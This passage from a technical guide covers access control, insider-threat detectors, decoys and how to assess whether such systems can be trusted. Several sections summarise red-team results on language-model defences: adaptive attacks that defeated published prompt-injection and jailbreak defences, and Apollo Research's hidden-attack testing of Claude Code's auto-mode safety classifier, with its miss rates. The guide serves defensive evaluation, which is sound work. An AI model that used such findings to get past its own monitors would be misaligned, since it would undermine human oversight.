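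A company can forbid some actions to everyone, such as downloading its model weights to a laptop. Such a rule uses no context signals about the person, so a convincing location or stated reason makes no difference. The team should check these rules against the rest of its policy, because Sarghaleh and Hazrati found that hand-written prohibitions often block legitimate work.

The policy also has to cover missing and conflicting signals. In their study of Android's Smart Lock, Chen and colleagues describe a phone that leaves a trusted place while connected to a trusted watch. Under one rule the phone should lock, and under another it should stay unlocked. They also describe a safer rule for when all the trusted signals disappear. The phone then requires a password, even if one of the signals returns.

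The right response to a missing device key depends on what the person wants to open. The system could let a session without a key open the staff handbook but not the model weights. If a session had a key and lost it, the system should require a new sign-in, because a fault or an attacker may have removed the key.

### Whether a model should ever grant access

The best argument for letting models grant access is that a large organisation may be unable to write an accurate policy. Administrators who can't write precise rules tend to allow too much access, and a model that can only refuse requests has to start from those broad permissions. Balogun and colleagues list wrongly assigned privileges among the problems that led researchers to apply machine learning to access control. Models may also refuse fewer legitimate requests. Nobi and colleagues' neural networks refused fewer than rule-mining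 algorithms did.

The argument against is that every writable signal becomes a possible way in, and nobody can read the policy to find the weak points. A wrongful grant can also do far more damage than a wrongful refusal. Suppose a request has a probability p of being hostile, a wrongful refusal costs C and a wrongful grant costs L. Granting has the lower expected cost when

p < C / (C + L)

If a wrongful refusal wastes $20 of somebody's time and a leak of meeting notes would cost $2,000, the system should grant access when p, the probability that the request is hostile, is below about 1%. For model weights worth $200 million, p would have to be below one in 10 million. A tester would need to examine about 30 million requests from a group, and find none hostile, to show with 95% confidence that the group's rate of hostile requests is that low.

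A model can therefore reasonably grant brief, logged access to files of little value, but written rules should control access to the most valuable ones. Policy mining offers a compromise for the files in between, because a person can approve each rule before it takes effect.

### Decoys

A decoy is a file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious. For example, an engineer's notes might contain a false password that grants no access and triggers an alarm when somebody tries it. iTnews' *Researchers feed infostealer gangs booby-trapped session cookies* describes researchers who infected their own machines with malware to see what criminals did with the stolen sessions.

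Decoys work best against a thief who has to search. Suppose a folder contains 1,000 files, ten of them decoys. A thief who opens 100 files at random has a 65% chance of opening at least one decoy, while one who opens ten has about a 10% chance. An insider who knows exactly where the weights are may never touch a decoy.

Decoys rarely cause false alarms, but backup and search programs open every file, so a decoy file needs exclusions for them, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A decoy password avoids this problem because a backup program copies it without trying to log in. Suppose honest staff open a decoy once a month, and one thief a year has a 65% chance of opening it. About 5% of the alerts would be real, but the team would have to read only about 13 a year.

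### A combination for the running example

Suppose the organisation of 2,000 people protects its model weights as follows. Only 50 engineers may work with the weights, and only by running jobs on a secure group of servers. No laptop may download the weights, and moving them anywhere else requires a second engineer's approval. Every sign-in requires a key stored in a company laptop, and every session stays bound to that laptop. The learned gatekeeper can refuse requests but can't add permissions.

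| Attack | What stops or exposes it | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password and copied browser | The laptop key | Persuading the help desk to register another laptop |
| Stolen session cookie | The cookie's short life | Working through the infected laptop |
| Colleague who inflates their own attributes | The written policy | Exploiting a mistake in the policy |
| Malware on an engineer's laptop | The download ban, the detector and decoys | Running harmful jobs that look normal |
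| Dishonest engineer | The download ban and the second approval | Deceiving or recruiting the second engineer |
| Slow poisoning of a baseline | A limit based on a frozen copy | Stealing less than the limit |
| Control of the server that runs the model | Limits on outgoing data and checks on answers | Leaking a small secret, such as a key |

The team can now use its detailed detector only on the 50 engineers, who produce about 25,000 events a day. Everyone else gets one score a day. With assumed rates of false alarms, an ordinary working day looks like this:

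| Source of alerts | Harmless cases a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detailed detector, 0.1% false positives | 25,000 events | 25 |
| Daily scores for other staff, 0.1% false positives | 1,950 people | 2 |
| Sessions that lose their laptop key, 0.25% | 2,000 sessions | 5 |
| Traffic that outgrows the frozen baseline | About 20 people a month | 1 |
| Decoys | One mistake a month | Under 0.1 |
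| Total | | About 33 |

Suppose that on a bad day, 12 of the 20 hostile events come from an outsider with stolen passwords and eight come from malware on an engineer's laptop. The laptop key blocks the outsider. With 90% recall, the detector flags about seven of the eight malware events. The team reads about 40 alerts, of which about 18% are real.

When the same detector ran on all million events, it raised about 1,000 false alarms and only 1.8% of its alerts were real. The improvement comes from giving it fewer harmless events to check. The team can also read every alert itself, so it doesn't have to risk letting a language model close real ones. However, the team will be slower to detect intruders who use anyone else's account.

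These results depend on the assumed rates. Engineers who work with the weights may behave less predictably than other staff, which could raise the detector's false positive rate for them. If that rate were 0.2%, the total would rise to about 58 false alarms a day, more than the team can read. Recall could also be much lower. Canale's complete system, which combined tuned rules, baselines, linked accounts and a language model, detected 61% of attacks in the first three simulated worlds and 57% in three new ones, but only 17% of attacks of types left out of the tuning. At that recall, the detector in the example would flag about one of the malware's eight events, although Canale counted whole attacks rather than events.

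The team also can't calculate the checks' combined miss rate by multiplying their individual miss rates. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% only if their failures were independent. Malware on an engineer's laptop has the right key, address and browser, and it can wait for the usual hours, so all four checks fail together. The download ban and the second engineer's approval still work, because neither depends on whether the laptop looks normal.

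## Deciding whether the system is good enough to rely on

The recall and false positive rates in the last example were assumptions, which an assessor has to replace with measurements. Published results are a poor substitute. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, and every paper made at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers used information that a working system would not have, for example by letting the test data influence training. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list of mistakes before designing an experiment.

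Such mistakes can be hard to see in the results. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's app store and malware from Chinese stores. It found 96% of the malware, but only 85% when the malware also came from Google's store, because it had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, since most of the apps were harmless.

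### Attack types left out of tuning

Developers tune a detector using its results on known attacks. An assessor should therefore ask for separate results on attack types not used in tuning. Canale wrote 16 attack types before tuning the rules and ten afterwards. In the first three simulated worlds, the complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) and 14 of 81 of the unfamiliar types (17%).

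The system's overall recall of 61% therefore depends on the mixture of attacks. If a share u of attacks is unfamiliar, then

recall = 0.88 × (1 − u) + 0.17 × u

In the simulation, u was 39%. Recall would be 81% if u were 10%, and 38% if u were 70%. Nobody knows the value of u for a real organisation, so the two separate figures are more useful than the average.

The ten later types may also have been harder to detect regardless of the tuning. A developer can check this by repeating the tuning several times, leaving out different attack types each time.

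The same problem affects harmless activity. Canale trained a neural network to recognise malware from the raw contents of program files. It flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools left out of its training. A company that adopted those tools after testing the detector would get many false alarms.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

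A developer who chooses the alert threshold after seeing the test results can pick whichever value looks best. Arp and colleagues count this among the ten mistakes. Citing a 2010 paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, they say that real network traffic varies so much that a threshold chosen in a laboratory may work quite differently in use.

Even with thresholds fixed in advance, a method can meet its false-alarm limit on average and still exceed it in some settings. In Canale's test with such thresholds and a limit of ten false alarms a day, the methods that combined tuned or strongly discounted signals averaged between 8.7 and 11.0, but each exceeded ten in two to four of the seven test worlds. One averaged 9.4 but exceeded the limit in four.

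Chance alone can cause much of this variation. If false alarms occur independently at an average of ten a day, about 42% of days will have more than ten. A team that can read 50 alarms a day and accepts exceeding that limit on one day in 20 should aim for an average of about 40. The last section's estimate of 33 is low enough if false alarms are independent, but real ones often come in bursts, so the assessor still needs the daily counts.

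### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, models trained to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

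The difference came largely from how the defences were tested. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, which tried to keep the model focused on the user's request, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate on the same set of tests rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attack. MetaPermit's main results also rely on AgentDojo's standard attacks.

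People were still better attackers than the automated methods. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the people somewhat, because a case counted as a human success if any one participant succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some tests could also see the defence's confidence score. An outsider trying to hide from a company's detector would usually learn much less about it. The results show that these defences can be broken, but not what share of real attacks would succeed, and the defences can still stop careless attackers.

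An assessor should tell the testers how the system works and ask them to record how many attempts they make. For a gatekeeper with a fixed list of inputs, the check with the most favourable values is a good first test because it takes little effort. A person should also confirm the results by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an attack can cause the model that grades it to give a wrong result.

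### Tests on attacks the builder never sees

A builder who learns of a successful attack may block that attack but not similar ones. Apollo Research designed its two-week test of Claude Code's auto mode to detect this. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded, with advice on how to stop them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

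The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across the shared and secret attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure may slightly overstate the improvement, because Anthropic had worked on the shared attacks directly but could not have tuned for the secret ones. If the miss rate on the secret attacks had also started at 12%, the changes would have reduced it to about 7.8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%), which is still a clear improvement.

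The 7% is the classifier's miss rate on attacks that Apollo built to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The dangers in ordinary traffic, such as an agent that misunderstands "clean up", are different and may be easier or harder to catch. The miss rate also doesn't measure how often dangerous actions occur or how many harmless ones the classifier blocks.

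Anthropic's evidence about ordinary use comes from sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. The rates across all sessions are unknown. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

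### What common datasets can show

Few companies publish records of their employees' behaviour, so researchers often use the CERT insider threat data, which simulate the computer logs of a large organisation over 500 days. Glasser and Lindauer, who helped to make the data, explain the main limitation in *Bridging the Gap* (2013). A test on the data can confirm that a detector finds people who use removable drives unusually often, but not that such people are more likely to be thieves in a real organisation, because the designers decided how the simulated thieves behave.

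Results also depend heavily on the version of the data. The table shows what a hypothetical detector would do if it flagged 90% of insiders and 1% of honest people:

| Version | People | Malicious insiders | Insiders flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 63 | 9 | 87% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 40 | About 10% |

*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, the easier version, and fewer than a quarter used version 6.2. The review concludes that the easier version has inflated results that do not carry over to working organisations.

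Canale also used version 4.2. Individual baselines found 89% of the attacks with 291 false alarms a day, while combined signals found about 46% with 1.5 to 5.4 false alarms a day. Combining signals also reduced both recall and false alarms in Canale's own simulation, but because both datasets are artificial, their agreement is limited evidence of how the system would perform in real use.

The Los Alamos data have the opposite limitation. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cyber-Security Events Data Set* contains real records from one organisation, covering program activity, address lookups and network traffic as well as the logins that Canale used. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Comprehensive, Multi-Source Cybersecurity Events*, an entry in a catalogue of datasets, notes that only the logins are labelled and that the only type of attack is the use of stolen credentials. The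 login records are good evidence of how many false alarms real users' habits can cause, but they can't show whether a detector would detect file theft or the slow poisoning of its baseline.

In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional malicious activity into records of real users. An organisation can do this with its own logs, which keeps the harmless activity realistic. But the inserted attack must not stand out for some irrelevant reason, such as a missing field or an unusual time format.

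Comparing the detector with a simple rule can expose an unrealistic test. Arp and colleagues did this with a recording of a botnet infecting a small network. The attack produced a large burst of traffic, and all the harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a neural-network detector caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic, while a rule that only counted the packets in each ten-second period caught 99.6%. The rule would probably miss a quieter infection, so its success shows that the recording was too easy a test to justify using the neural network.

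### How many trials are enough

Suppose a tester tries 50 different attacks and the system misses none. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)^50

At a miss rate of 6%, the chance is about 4.5%. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which the chance is exactly 5%, which here is 5.8%. A perfect score in 50 trials is therefore compatible with a system that misses about one attack in 17. A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials:

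| Attacks tried, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 50 trials would raise the limit to 9.1%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester ran five attacks ten times each and every repeat of an attack had the same outcome, there would effectively be only five trials, and the limit would be 45%. The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones tried. Canale's language model failed against none of the 25 attacks that depended on it in the first worlds, but it failed against four of 23 in new worlds.

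Even a miss rate of 6% may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 6% chance of success, has a 71% chance of getting through at least once.

False positive rates are much easier to test because harmless events are plentiful. Showing that the rate is below 0.003% takes about 100,000 harmless events without a false alarm, which the organisation of 2,000 people produces in less than three hours. But one morning's logs are not enough, because many of those events come from the same people doing the same work and so are not independent either.

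### An acceptance checklist

The organisation should decide what results it will accept before it sees them. The assessor can then ask for the following evidence:

| Evidence | Send it back if |
|---|---|
| A list of writable signals, and a test with their most favourable values | A request that the system should refuse gets through |
| Separate recall for familiar and unfamiliar attack types | The developer gives only an overall figure |
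| False alarms for each day on the organisation's own logs, with a fixed threshold | Busy days exceed what the team can read |
| An attack by people who know the design | They used only a standard list, or did not record their attempts |
| An outside test with secret attacks | The builder saw all the attacks before the final test |
| The number of attacks lost, if a model closes alerts | The developer counts only closed alerts |
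| The number of different attacks tried | The highest compatible miss rate is above the agreed limit |
| A comparison with a simple rule | The simple rule does just as well |

A system that fails one of these tests may still be useful in a smaller role. A detector with poor recall on unfamiliar attacks can supplement alerts from other tools, as long as nobody treats a lack of alerts as proof of safety. An access control model that attackers can fool can still trigger requests for further proof of identity.

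### When to test again

Canale recommends replaying simulated attacks every night and comparing the results with earlier ones. This can reveal a broken log or a faulty update, but it covers only the attacks in the collection. Several other changes call for a new test:

- The false positive rate drifts. Canale set a malware detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Over the next 11 months, the actual rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, although the detector ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before.
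- Alerts suddenly become rarer. A log may have stopped arriving. When Canale removed the logs of running programs from the simulation, one method's recall fell from 72% to 28%.
- The supplier changes the model, its instructions or the facts it receives. Earlier test results may not apply to the new version.
- The organisation grows, reorganises or launches a product. Harmless behaviour changes, and more events compete for the same analysts' attention.
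- Somebody adds a signal or removes a check. An attacker may be able to write to the new signal, or may no longer need to forge an old one.
- A real attack gets through. The team should add it to the nightly collection and test variants that the developers haven't seen.
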